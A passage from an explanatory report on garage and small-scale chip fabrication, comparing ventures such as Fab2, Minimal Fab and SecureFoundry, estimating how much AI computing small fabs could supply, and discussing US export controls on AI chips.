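The calculation favors the garage in other ways. If the lab made only ten runs a year, a working chip would cost about $1,160 at the same failure rate. Each chip would span about ten of the stepper's exposures, so the operator would have to align the later layers by hand. The $450 figure also excludes the months it takes to get a new process working. Someone without a lab who wants just one chip would have to pay for the whole lab first.

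### Where the garage is better

The garage's clearest advantage is that the operator can correct a drawing and expose the new version within minutes, without waiting for masks. If failures are independent and occur at a rate of one in 500, a batch of ten chips would have about a 77% chance of including a working one. A lab could attempt such a batch on well over a hundred working days while a Tiny Tapeout customer waits for one delivery.

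For ordinary digital circuits, though, an FPGA is a faster option than either kind of fab. It is a chip whose logic a user can reconfigure with software within minutes. Tiny Tapeout sells an FPGA-based development kit for €90. Fast fabrication is therefore most useful when the goal is to test the device itself, such as a new sensor or transistor layout.

A lab that owns its tools can also use materials that a foundry would refuse because they might contaminate its machines. Speciality fabs offer unusual materials, but their customers have to follow a set process, while a garage lab can change its recipe between runs.

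Microfluidic devices may be the best match. They move tiny amounts of liquid through channels, and a simple one may need just one patterned layer. It needs no gate oxide or accurate alignment between layers, so a stepper that draws 2 µm lines could already be good enough. Gonzalez and colleagues also suggest tiny mechanical devices and light-guiding structures. So far they have used only one type of photoresist in the Hacker Fab, and they expect microfluidic devices to need another type and a matching light source.

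A stepper that costs about $3,000 in parts may be more useful to some research groups than access to a better tool elsewhere. Gonzalez and colleagues put the price of used commercial lithography equipment at $50,000 or more. They also cite a homemade system that costs about $12,000 and draws 1 to 2 µm features but needs masks.

For teaching, a failed chip can be as useful as a working one. Hacker Fab students handle every step and can look for the one that went wrong, whereas Tiny Tapeout customers learn to design a chip but never see the wafer.

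### Where the garage falls short

A 180 nm process has to align its layers to within about 60 nm, by the rule of thumb that overlay error should be no more than a third of the feature size. The Hacker Fab stepper aligns layers to within 5 µm, which is more than 80 times too coarse.

Uniformity is a problem even at large feature sizes. Many amplifiers and memories need neighbouring transistors to behave almost identically, but Zeloof's devices varied a lot even within a day. Gonzalez and colleagues don't report how much their transistors vary across a sample or between runs, so a designer can't know how much variation a circuit has to tolerate.

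None of the garage builds comes with an estimate of how long its transistors will last. Commercial foundries estimate this by stressing sample transistors with heat and high voltage. A Tiny Tapeout customer also gets an untested chip, but it is made with a process that has been in production for years.

Shared-run customers also get a process design kit, a set of files with layout rules, models of how each device behaves, and ready-made circuit blocks. A designer can use it to simulate thousands of transistors before ordering anything. GlobalFoundries, SkyWater and IHP each have a process with an open kit, and wafer.space provides a template that turns a circuit described in code into a finished layout.

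A garage lab could write its own design kit by making and measuring many transistors, but it might have to repeat all the measurements each time it changed its recipe.

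## Could purpose-built small fabs narrow the gap?

A garage fab lacks accurate alignment, stable recipes and measured models of its devices. A team with enough money and full-time engineers can develop these, at least on old processes. Several companies and a Japanese research programme are trying to do so in fabs far smaller than an ordinary commercial one. They have shown that a fab can fit in a room, but have published little to suggest that it can make chips as dense as the 180 nm ones hobbyists can already order.

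### Fab2

Fab2 has the most money of these ventures and the closest link to garage fabrication. Zeloof and Keller founded it in 2022 as Atomic Semi and renamed it in July 2026 to stress their plan for a "fab fab", a factory that mass-produces small fabs. Tom's Hardware reports that the company designs everything itself, down to the pumps, valves and gas lines. It builds these parts into machines and the machines into fabs. It also develops Studio, a browser-based program for drawing and simulating chips.

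Atomic Semi's job advertisement suggests that much of this hardware exists. The company's technicians make metal parts and circuit boards, assemble the tools and help install finished fabs. The company also has electron-beam writers. The advertisement doesn't mention any chips the company has made.

Fab2 reportedly raised $15 million in 2023, in a round led by the OpenAI Startup Fund that valued it at about $100 million. In September 2026 it announced another $500 million at a valuation of $3.7 billion. Protagonist probably led that round. Simplify's *Fab2*, a profile on a jobs site, reprints a Crunchbase account that names Fundomo as the lead investor, but it also reprints one from Frontrun, a service that tracks venture investors, which names Protagonist and cites Protagonist's own announcement. The new money is a lot for developing small tools but very little for an advanced fab, since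 it would buy only about two EUV scanners.

The company had around 84 employees in May 2026, according to the data firm Tracxn, and Built In's *Fab2* lists 105. Simplify shows 57 open jobs.

The size of the company's space in Texas is harder to establish. In April 2026 Zeloof announced a site of about 120,000 square feet in Austin for its headquarters and fab. Fab2's website also lists a 30,000-square-foot factory in Lockhart, about 30 miles south. But the Austin American-Statesman found no state record of such a large Austin site, according to 商傳媒's *前科技高管晶片新創遷總部 奧斯汀成美半導體新據點* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of its reporting. The records show a $3.9 million project to convert about 13,600 square feet of a warehouse into offices and research space in two phases, the second due to finish in February 2027. The head of Lockhart's economic development corporation said that Fab2 had no plant there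 and had never contacted her office.

The first phase covers 6,000 square feet and costs $1.5 million, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026). The tenant is not providing the funds, according to the same entry, so the landlord is apparently paying for at least part of the work. The larger sites may still exist, since a company can lease a building without renovating it, and Built In lists a Fab2 job in Lockhart. The company also still has its original 25,000-square-foot site in San Francisco.

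The lack of public results is the bigger gap. As of September 2026, Simplify notes, Fab2 had not disclosed its revenue, yields, customer volumes or number of fabs shipped. Tom's Hardware cites the chips Zeloof made as a teenager, years before the company existed, as the "proof point" for the concept. Start-ups often keep their results secret, so Fab2 may have made much better chips since then, but outsiders have no way to tell.

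### Minimal Fab and InchFab

Japan's Minimal Fab programme has a longer record. It began at AIST, a national research institute, and uses wafers half an inch (12.5 mm) across. Each process has its own machine, about 30 cm wide. Operators move the wafer between machines in a small sealed carrier that docks with each one. Only the insides of the carrier and the machines have to be very clean, so people can work in an ordinary room.

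Each machine handles one wafer at a time, so an operator doesn't have to wait for a batch to fill up. The lithography machine draws the pattern with a chip of tiny mirrors, as the Hacker Fab stepper does. The programme aimed to sell a complete line for about ¥500 million (a few million dollars), roughly a thousandth of the price it assumed for a large fab.

Researchers have used Minimal Fab's machines to make working transistors and simple CMOS circuits, which Hacker Fab has yet to do. The published devices mostly have gates measured in microns, so their feature sizes are closer to those of garage builds than to those of a 180 nm foundry. Minimal Fab improves on a garage by using standard machines that pass wafers to each other without exposing them to the room.

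The small wafer also has disadvantages. Its area is about 123 mm², less than a sixth that of an H100 die, so a Minimal Fab line couldn't make such a die even if it could draw the pattern. A small wafer also loses a larger share of its area at the edge, where resist piles up and films are uneven. If the outermost millimetre is unusable, a half-inch wafer loses about 29% of its area and a 300 mm wafer about 1%.

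InchFab, which grew out of research at MIT, uses two-inch wafers, each just big enough for one H100-sized die. It once offered its tools for sale, but now seems to emphasize its fabrication services. In *Prototype Lab for ECE Department*, a message to a mailing list for university laboratories, Trevino (2025) describes the company's equipment as smaller, cheaper and modular, and says the company applies it "specifically to foundry services". Trevino directs Columbia University's nanofabrication labs.

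InchFab's natural customers are developers of sensors, microfluidic devices and tiny mechanical parts. These products often need unusual manufacturing processes and can work well with features of a micron or more, so a small foundry competes for this work with university labs and speciality fabs rather than with TSMC.

### Why fabs grew large

Chipmaking tools are so expensive that companies have a strong financial reason to build large fabs. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* reports that TSMC has budgeted $14.0 billion for tools and equipment and $8.6 billion for buildings and other property at a proposed fab. The article estimates that a production unit for 2 nm-class chips, starting about 20,000 wafers a month, costs $25 billion to $35 billion. Spread over five years of full production, that is roughly $21,000 to $29,000 per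 wafer, before materials, electricity or wages. If the unit ran at a tenth of its capacity, the cost per wafer would be ten times higher.

A single tool shows the same effect. Suppose an EUV scanner costs $250 million, lasts five years and exposes 220 wafers an hour 80% of the time. Each exposure then costs about $32 in equipment. A prototyping business that exposed 1,000 wafers a year on the same scanner would have to recover $50,000 from each wafer.

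Larger wafers help for a similar reason. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm one, but many steps, such as heating the wafer or loading it into a vacuum chamber, don't take 2.25 times as long. A large fab can also keep all its machines busy. If one step takes four times as long as the next, the fab can buy four machines for the slower step and one for the faster. A small fab with one machine of each type has to leave most of them idle much of the time, and a single breakdown stops the whole production line.

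Engineers also learn about their process by making many chips. If a small fab makes 15 chips and they all work, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,000 chips without a failure, the limit falls to 0.3%. A fab that makes few chips therefore takes much longer to find its rarer faults, which determine the yield of large chips.

Some of these reasons matter less for prototypes. Someone who needs five chips this week may be willing to pay a hundred times the normal price for each, and maskless lithography removes the cost of the masks. A small fab can also avoid queues. In a large fab, wafers spend much of their time waiting for machines, because managers want to keep the machines busy. A prototyping fab can leave machines idle so that they are free when a wafer arrives.

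But a small fab still has to pay to develop a process. A gate insulator has to be as thin and clean on a half-inch wafer as on a large one, and finding the right recipe may take as many experiments. Shared wafer runs have already made prototypes on old processes so cheap that a company like Fab2 has little to gain by competing on price. It has to sell speed, or processes that the shared runs don't offer.

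### Many electron beams at once

The electron beam is also slow, which is why Tom's Hardware considers Fab2's method suitable only for prototypes and small production runs. The obvious remedy is to use many beams at once.

Equal beams share the work, so ten of them finish in a tenth of the time. A single 1 nA beam needs 8.5 days, or about 204 hours, for one fine layer of an H100-sized die at a dose of 300 µC/cm² and 30% coverage. Cutting this to one hour therefore takes 204 beams. More demanding resists and weaker beams raise the number:

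| Dose | Beams needed at 1 nA each | Beams needed at 50 pA each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 µC/cm² | 204 | 4,070 |
| 350 µC/cm² (PMMA) | 238 | 4,749 |
| 700 µC/cm² (HSQ) | 475 | 9,497 |

If moving the stage and recalibrating the beams take up half the hour, these numbers double. The beams also have to be aligned with each other. A beam that points 20 nm to one side misplaces every shape it draws, and a dead beam leaves gaps unless another covers its area.

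Ordinary network equipment can deliver the data at this speed. On a 5 nm grid, the die has about 33 trillion points. At one bit per point, the machine has to receive about 9 gigabits per second to finish in an hour.

An hour per layer would be useful for a prototype, but it is far slower than a factory. An EUV scanner running at 220 wafers an hour patterns one layer on about 13,200 such dies in that time. To match that rate, an electron-beam machine would need about 2.7 million beams of 1 nA and more than 100 terabits of data per second.

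### Mapper and its successors

The Dutch company Mapper, founded in 2000 by researchers from Delft University of Technology, spent most of two decades on this idea. Its last machine split one electron source into about 65,000 beams and used light signals to switch each beam on and off. The machine was supposed to pattern about one 300 mm wafer per hour, and Mapper planned faster versions that a chipmaker could group in clusters.

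Mapper went bankrupt in December 2018, and ASML bought its intellectual property soon afterwards. Mapper had built working hardware, which the French research institute CEA-Leti had tested, but the hardware was too slow for large chipmakers. By the time of the bankruptcy, EUV scanners were about to enter mass production, so the customers who could have paid for further development had a faster alternative.

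SecureFoundry, a company based in Fort Worth, now offers what is probably the same technology. Its system has 65,000 electron beams, the same number as Mapper's, and Dallas Innovates describes it as based on an architecture "originally pioneered in Europe". SecureFoundry also has an office in the Netherlands. It runs the machine in secure American facilities rather than selling it, and serves defence contractors, research institutions and commercial customers, including those who need small runs or replacements for obsolete parts.

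Its chief executive, Lex Keen, says the machine patterned a full 100 mm wafer in 15 minutes in testing. At that rate, one layer of an H100-sized die would take about a minute and a half. A 300 mm wafer would take two and a quarter hours, about 500 times as long as on an EUV scanner.

The claim is physically plausible, because at the same dose and pattern density as before, each of the 65,000 beams would need to deliver only about 0.12 nA. But Keen gives no line width for the test, and SecureFoundry describes the machine as suited to nodes from 22 to 65 nm. Under Tennant's law, writing speed is proportional to the fifth power of feature size, so drawing 22 nm features should take about 225 times as long as drawing 65 nm ones. A wafer that takes 15 minutes at 65 nm could take more than two days at 22 nm. Dallas Innovates also reports no overlay or yield figures and no finished chip, and all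 of its performance figures come from the company.

SecureFoundry scans each wafer twice so that the second pass can fill in whatever the first missed. This should help with dead beams, though it can't correct a beam that draws in the wrong place.

Multibeam, a Californian company led by the chip-equipment pioneer David Lam, puts many small electron columns side by side instead of splitting one source into many beams. This keeps the beams apart, so their electrons repel each other less, but each column needs its own calibration. In 2024 Multibeam named SkyWater, the foundry behind Tiny Tapeout's earlier 130 nm chips, as its first customer. An order from a working foundry is better evidence than a laboratory picture, although it doesn't show how the machine performs in production.

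Chipmakers already depend on multi-beam writing to make masks. The Austrian company IMS Nanofabrication sells mask writers with about 262,000 beams, which casts doubt on SecureFoundry's statement that no other electron-beam technology can match its scale. These machines take around ten hours to write one mask, which is acceptable because a scanner can then use the mask to print thousands of wafers. A direct-write machine has to write the pattern again for every chip.

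### Stamps, X-rays and atoms

Canon is trying to avoid both slow beams and expensive optics. Its nanoimprint machine presses a patterned mask into liquid resist, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light and pulls the mask away. No lens projects the pattern, so diffraction doesn't limit how fine it can be. Canon put the machine on sale in 2023 and says it can print lines as narrow as 14 nm, which the company says is enough for the 5 nm node. The Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium, received one in 2024.

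Nanoimprint suits simple, repetitive chips such as memory better than it suits prototypes, because each new design needs a new mask that is difficult to make. The mask's lines have to be written with an electron beam and be as fine as those on the chip, whereas the lines on a scanner's mask can be four times larger. The mask also touches the wafer, so a trapped particle can damage it and leave the same defect in every later chip. A small fab with a nanoimprint machine would have a cheaper way to print fine lines, but it would still have to align dozens of layers to within a few nanometres.

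Substrate, a San Francisco start-up, wants to pattern chips with X-rays. Its system produces them using electrons accelerated to nearly the speed of light, according to Sacra, an investor-research site. The company says the technology can pattern chips at the 2 nm node and beyond. It has published pictures of features about 12 nm wide in resist, but these don't show that the tool can align layers, avoid defects or run all day. Sacra says Substrate had no revenue when it raised $100 million in October 2025.

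Velazquez (2025), in *Semiconductor Startup Substrate Secures $100M at $1B Valuation*, describes Substrate's aim as producing chips at scale with its own lithography machines, so Substrate is also not trying to build a small fab. If it succeeded, an advanced fab might become cheaper, but it would still be a factory containing a particle accelerator.

Lace, a Norwegian start-up, proposes to draw patterns with helium atoms. Their wavelength is less than a tenth of a nanometre, so diffraction would not be a practical limit. Because the atoms carry no charge, they don't repel each other as electrons do, but they are also hard to steer or focus. Neither Lace nor Substrate is known to have made a working chip with its method, and both are much further from a product than Canon or Multibeam.

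### How strong is Keller's case for small fabs?

Keller argues that chip tools are so large and expensive partly because of the wafers they handle. In an interview paraphrased by Xebec, he describes a company that makes equipment "like ASML", but for pieces of silicon much smaller than a wafer, so the equipment doesn't have to throw 50 kg around at more than 100 miles per hour. The speed is an exaggeration, since scanner stages move at metres per second. But the principle is sound, because a lighter stage needs less force, shakes the machine less and is easier to stop precisely.

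But a light stage doesn't solve the main problem of an electron-beam writer, which is that the beam is slow. A commercial scanner needs a fast stage because each exposure takes only a fraction of a second. A single-beam writer takes hours or days to write, and its stage is idle for nearly all of that time. A smaller chip area does help, and a company that makes only chips of about 1 mm² may never need thousands of beams.

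A vacuum chamber ten times smaller in every direction has a thousandth of the volume, so it needs less gas and empties faster. But it has ten times as much wall area per unit of volume, and residue on the walls can change how a plasma etches. A recipe from a large machine may therefore not work in a small one.

Building every tool in-house is also risky. Fab2's engineers can change a machine as soon as they find a fault, without waiting for a supplier. But when a transistor fails, they have to check the machine as well as the recipe, because both are new. Intel had trouble moving processes between its own factories even when it used established commercial equipment. Even ASML, which Keller takes as his model, buys its lasers from TRUMPF and its optics from Zeiss.

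Some evidence supports the promise of chips in hours. Students at Carnegie Mellon made simple transistors in just under ten hours. A more complex chip would take longer. If each of the 30 layers in a 1 mm² chip took 15 minutes to write and 45 minutes to etch, coat, clean and check, the chip would take 30 hours of continuous work. This would still be far quicker than the four to six months that wafer.space needs, and even a week would be a large improvement for someone who has to revise a design several times.

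There is much less evidence for Keller's suggestion that fast printing could make small fabs useful beyond prototypes. SecureFoundry's claimed speed would be enough for small production runs at older nodes, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it. Its machine also came after many years of work and the bankruptcy of an earlier company.

The "fab fab" is a different answer to the same problem. It moves the economies of scale from making chips to making fabs. Many manufactured goods get cheaper by a fairly steady percentage each time total production doubles. If each doubling cut the cost of a small fab by 20%, the thousandth would cost about 11% as much as the first. More buyers could afford a fab at that price, but reaching it would take a thousand sales, and Fab2 has not yet named a customer.

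## How much AI computing could a small fab supply?

No small fab is close to making an H100, but useful AI computing doesn't require an H100. A small fab could try to make many weaker chips instead, or make chips for smaller AI models. Whether that would work depends on how much silicon and electricity an older process needs for the same arithmetic, how many working chips the fab can make, and how much arithmetic the model requires.

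### The H100 on older processes

At the Intel 4004's density, the H100's transistors would cover more than 400 m². The area falls quickly on later processes, as three older Nvidia graphics processors show. For the 4004, the table uses the higher of two common counts, 2,300 transistors rather than 2,200:

| Process | Example | Transistors per mm² | Silicon for 80 billion transistors | Chips needed |
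|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µm | Intel 4004 (1971) | 190 | 417 m² | 35 million |
| 130 nm | GeForce 6800 Ultra (2004) | 770,000 | 0.10 m² | 360 |
| 65 nm | GeForce GTX 280 (2008) | 2.4 million | 0.033 m² | 57 |
| 28 nm | GeForce GTX Titan X (2015) | 13 million | 0.006 m² | 10 |
| 4N | H100 (2022) | 98 million | 0.0008 m² | 1 |

These are dense commercial designs. At the 250,000 transistors per mm² estimated earlier for a Tiny Tapeout tile, the 130 nm version would cover 0.32 m².

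A machine made of 4004s would be about 20 metres across. Signals travel through ordinary wiring at roughly half the speed of light, so a signal would take about 140 nanoseconds to cross the machine. That is 250 clock cycles for an H100, but the 4004 ran at only 740 kHz, so a signal could cross the machine ten times in one cycle. The slow transistors would therefore limit the machine more than its size would. If it did the same work per cycle as an H100, it would perform about 400 billion operations per second, fewer than a modern phone.

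Heat would be a bigger problem. At about half a watt per 4004, the machine would draw 17 megawatts and use about 60 million times as much energy per operation as an H100.

Distance matters more on the later processes because their clocks are faster. At the H100's 1.8 GHz, a signal travels about 8 cm per cycle, roughly the width of the 28 nm version. The 130 nm version would be four times as wide and split across 360 chips. Thousands of short wires can carry data at once within a chip, but far fewer connect it to its neighbours, and sending a bit between chips takes more energy. At their rated power, 360 of the older 130 nm graphics processors would draw roughly 30 to 40 kilowatts, compared with the H100's 700 watts, and run at less than a quarter of its clock speed.

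### What a training run needs

Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over a huge amount of text or other data. The number of chips a developer needs is the total number of operations divided by what one chip can do in the time available:

chips = operations / (speed × utilisation × time)

An H100 has a top speed of 990 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, meaning the chips achieve 40% of their top speed in practice, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 146,000 H100s 100 days.

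The research institute Epoch AI gives that number of operations for xAI's Grok 4, which it still listed in September 2026 as the largest known training run. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives a newer estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, of almost 10²⁷ operations, about twice as many. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, gives the same figure, credits it to the New York Times and says that it is based on Epoch's estimates.

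The reported hardware is consistent with this. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 100,000 graphics processors for 90 to 120 days. If these were Blackwell chips, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100, and ran at 40% utilisation, they would have performed 0.8 to 1.0 × 10²⁷ operations.

Some leading models need much less. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that this includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied to that post that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

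| Training run | Estimated operations | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2.3 × 10²¹ | Less than 1 |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 760 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6,100 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Below 10²⁶ | Fewer than 29,000 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 146,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Almost 10²⁷ | Almost 292,000 |

The GPT-2 figure comes from Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*. Internazionale's figure is more than twice as high, which indicates how uncertain these estimates are. For scale, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act puts extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer could reach that threshold in 100 days with about 2,900 H100s.

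### How many H100-class chips could an electron beam make?

A 1 nA electron beam takes about 8.5 days to write one fine layer of an H100-sized die. If the die has 20 such layers, writing them takes 170 days, so one beam can finish about two dies a year. This assumes that every die works and that all other steps take no time. At that rate, making the 146,000 chips for a Grok 4-sized run would take 68,000 beam-years.

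A machine that wrote a thousand times faster could write about 2,150 dies a year, and 68 such machines could write the whole fleet's dies in a year. SecureFoundry claims an even faster machine, but for much coarser processes than the H100's.

Defects would then become the main obstacle. At 0.1 defects per cm², about TSMC's level, 44% of the dies would be perfect, and writing the fleet in a year would take 154 machines. At 1 defect per cm², a machine that wrote 2,150 dies a year would produce one perfect die about every 19 months. The real loss would be smaller, because dies with a few defects can still be usable. Even so, a small fab would need to get close to TSMC's defect rate before faster writing helped much. An EUV scanner running 80% of the time could expose 20 layers on all 146,000 dies in about 12 days.

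### AI chips on mature nodes

The best argument for small fabs is that they don't have to copy the H100. Google began using its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 2015. It made the chip on a 28 nm process, although more advanced processes were already available. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a chip with 65,536 small multipliers and a top speed of 92 trillion operations per second.

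The TPU could do so much on an old process because it only ran models that Google had already trained, mostly using 8-bit whole numbers. An 8-bit multiplier is much smaller than the circuits for more precise numbers, so more of them fit on a chip. A trained model usually still works well when its numbers are rounded to 8 bits. Training normally needs more precision, because it makes many tiny adjustments that rounding could wipe out.

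At its rated 75 watts, the TPU used about 0.8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The H100 uses about 0.35 picojoules for 8-bit work, so seven years of progress cut the energy per operation by only a little more than half. This comparison understates the improvement because the H100's 700 watts also power much faster memory.

Published figures for individual circuits also show lower energy use at smaller nodes. Mark Horowitz of Stanford University estimated in 2014 that an 8-bit multiplication takes about 0.2 picojoules at 45 nm. In 2021, Google engineers gave a figure of 0.07 picojoules at 7 nm.

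The table below uses the TPU to estimate what older processes could do. It keeps the TPU's die area of about 331 mm² and reduces the number of multipliers in line with the densities of the Nvidia chips above. Energy per operation follows the CV² rule, with typical supply voltages of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 volts. The clock speeds at 65 and 130 nm are assumptions.

| | 28 nm (the real TPU) | 65 nm | 130 nm |
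|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit multipliers | 65,536 | 12,000 | 3,800 |
| Chip area per multiplier | 0.005 mm² | 0.028 mm² | 0.087 mm² |
| Clock speed | 700 MHz | 400 MHz | 200 MHz |
| Operations per second | 92 trillion | 9.6 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| Energy per operation | 0.8 pJ | 2.8 pJ | 6.7 pJ |
| Power | 75 W | 27 W | 10 W |

A garage fab falls far short of all of these columns. An 8-bit multiplier needs roughly 2,000 transistors, which would occupy about 12 mm² with 5 µm gates and a layout like that of Zeloof's Z2. At the Z2's estimated defect density, only about two in a million of these multipliers would work.

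### Running a model, and the memory it needs

Running a language model takes far less arithmetic than training one. The model produces text in tokens, which are short pieces of words, and each token takes about two operations per parameter. A small model with a billion parameters needs about a trillion operations to write a 500-token answer. The estimated 130 nm chip could do that arithmetic in less than a second.

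The chip couldn't read data from memory fast enough to reach that speed. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up a gigabyte, and the chip has to read nearly all of it for every token. The GeForce 6800 Ultra, a 130 nm graphics card, could read about 35 gigabytes per second from its memory, so a chip with the same memory connection could produce at most about 35 tokens per second. That is still faster than most people read, but it would use only about 5% of the chip's arithmetic speed.

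The 65 nm GeForce GTX 280 could read about 142 gigabytes per second from memory, and the 28 nm Titan X could read 336. At the Titan X's speed, a model with eight billion parameters could produce up to about 40 tokens per second. So a fab with a good 28 nm process could make a chip that runs a fairly capable model for one person, and a 130 nm fab could do the same with a small model.

For a single user, the old process doesn't waste much energy. Horowitz's figures imply that fetching one byte from ordinary memory takes about 160 picojoules or more. The two operations on that byte would add about 13 picojoules at 130 nm and less than 1 on an H100. But a data centre can fetch a parameter once and use it for many customers' requests at once. Most of the energy can then go into arithmetic, which the advanced chip does far more efficiently.

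The memory would have to come from another manufacturer. Even Google's TPU had only 28 mebibytes on the chip, about 3% of what a billion-parameter model needs, and relied on separate memory chips for the rest. The speed of those chips limited four of the six applications that Jouppi and colleagues tested. A 130 nm fab could make a gigabyte of the fast memory used inside processors, but the storage cells alone would cover more than half of a 200 mm wafer. The small AI accelerator on wafer.space's second run has two kilobytes of memory and would need 500,000 times as much to reach a gigabyte.

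Memory matters even more for AI agents, which work through long tasks and keep a lot of earlier text available. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, describes an index that Epoch AI built for this kind of work. The index assumes that each request already has 262,000 tokens of context in memory, and it accounts for memory size, memory speed and the links between chips. By this index, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips can do the work of eight H200s, a much bigger advantage than in peak arithmetic. The index is theoretical, and in a test with the model Kimi K3 the GB300 reached only about half the predicted speed. Still, a small fab that paired a good processor with slow memory would be even further behind in this work than its arithmetic suggests.

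### A year of production

A professional small fab that processed 1,000 wafers a year, each 200 mm across, would make about 50,000 TPU-sized chips a year if it matched TSMC's defect rate of 0.1 per cm². About 70 dies of that size fit on a wafer, and 72% of them would work. No small fab has shown results like these. At 1 defect per cm², output would fall to about 2,600 chips a year.

The table's training-time estimates assume that the chip is redesigned to train models and does so at a quarter of its 8-bit speed, as the first TPU ran at a quarter of its 8-bit speed with 16-bit numbers. They also assume 40% utilisation, which is generous for 50,000 chips with slow links between them.

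| One year's output | 130 nm | 65 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent in H100s (8-bit arithmetic) | 38 | 240 | 2,300 |
| Power | 0.5 MW | 1.3 MW | 3.8 MW |
| Time to train GPT-3.5 | 11 years | 1.7 years | 65 days |
| Time to train GPT-4 | 88 years | 14 years | 17 months |
| Time to train Grok 4 | 2,100 years | 330 years | 34 years |

The 28 nm result is substantial. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms, so a model trained today with as much computing as GPT-4 would probably be better than GPT-4.

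But 28 nm is also the hardest of the three for a small fab to reach. At SecureFoundry's claimed speed, writing one layer on a 200 mm wafer would take about an hour. If that speed applies at 65 nm, two or three machines could write 20 layers on 1,000 wafers in a year. By Tennant's law, the same work at 28 nm would take about 150 machines. The alternative is an immersion scanner, but a company that could buy and run one would have little reason to make only 1,000 wafers a year.

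Even 2,300 H100s' worth of chips would add little to the world's supply. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of 15 million. The largest known AI data centre has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. iXBT gives a slower 2.6-fold rise in peak 8-bit arithmetic for the year to mid-2026, but even at that rate the world would add 2,300 H100 equivalents in less than an hour.

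Companies that want large amounts of AI computing are planning enormous factories instead. Tom's Hardware contrasts Fab2 with Terafab, a chip factory that Tesla and SpaceX have announced for Austin at a cost of up to $119 billion.

Small fabs could matter more for AI that has to run inside a particular device. A 130 or 65 nm chip could recognise speech, sort images from a sensor or run a small language model for one user. Ordinary chips already do this cheaply, so a small fab would mainly attract buyers who need an unusual sensor on the same chip or want to control where the chip comes from.

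Fast prototyping could also help people design new AI hardware, such as a more efficient multiplier or memory cell, but a large foundry would still have to make the final product.

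## Does small-scale fabrication open a way around controls on AI chips?

Under optimistic assumptions, a small fab working at 28 nm could supply the equivalent of about 2,300 H100s a year. The world adds more AI computing power than that in an hour, but controls on AI chips are also meant to restrict who gets it. A few thousand accelerators could matter if they went to someone governments had tried to keep from getting any. So far no small fab can make them, and anyone who wants to get around the controls has easier options.

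### Why governments regulate the hardware

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. The first two are hard to control because people can copy them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, gives four reasons why computing power is easier to govern:

- It is detectable, because large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of electricity.
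- It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to hand over a physical chip.
- It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and the operations they perform.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, because a few companies dominate steps such as chip design, EUV lithography and fabrication.

That concentration persists in 2026. ASML is the only company that sells EUV scanners. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are the only companies with processes at around the 3 nm level or beyond, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Anyone who wants to build a chip like the H100 depends on several of these companies.

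Small fabs mainly threaten the last of the four properties. A large training run on homemade chips would be easier to detect, because chips made with old processes use so much electricity. The 130 nm chips estimated earlier would draw almost 20 times as much power as H100s for the same 8-bit arithmetic.

Controls on AI chips are based on the premise that nobody outside this supply chain can make chips useful for training or running large models. A garage fab that could make such chips would undermine that premise. A 130 nm chip could run a small model for one person, but the controls are not aimed at that.

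### What the rules cover

The United States has controlled exports of AI chips and the machines that make them since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls and has revised them several times. They apply to exports from the United States, shipments between other countries and some transfers within those countries. They don't stop an American from making an AI chip in a garage in the United States and using it there.

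The chip rules score each chip by its "total processing performance", which is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. Under thresholds set in October 2023, a chip generally needs a licence for China if it scores 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more if it is also very fast for its size. Google's first TPU would score only 736, so copies made by a small fab would fall below both thresholds.

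In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed US export rules for some chips, replacing a presumption of denial for China and Macau with case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, but a Blackwell chip, which is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, would score too high.

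In return, the exporter has to meet several conditions:

- American customers must not have to wait longer for their own orders.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers.
- The exporter must list any remote users based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or four other places, or whose parent company is based there.

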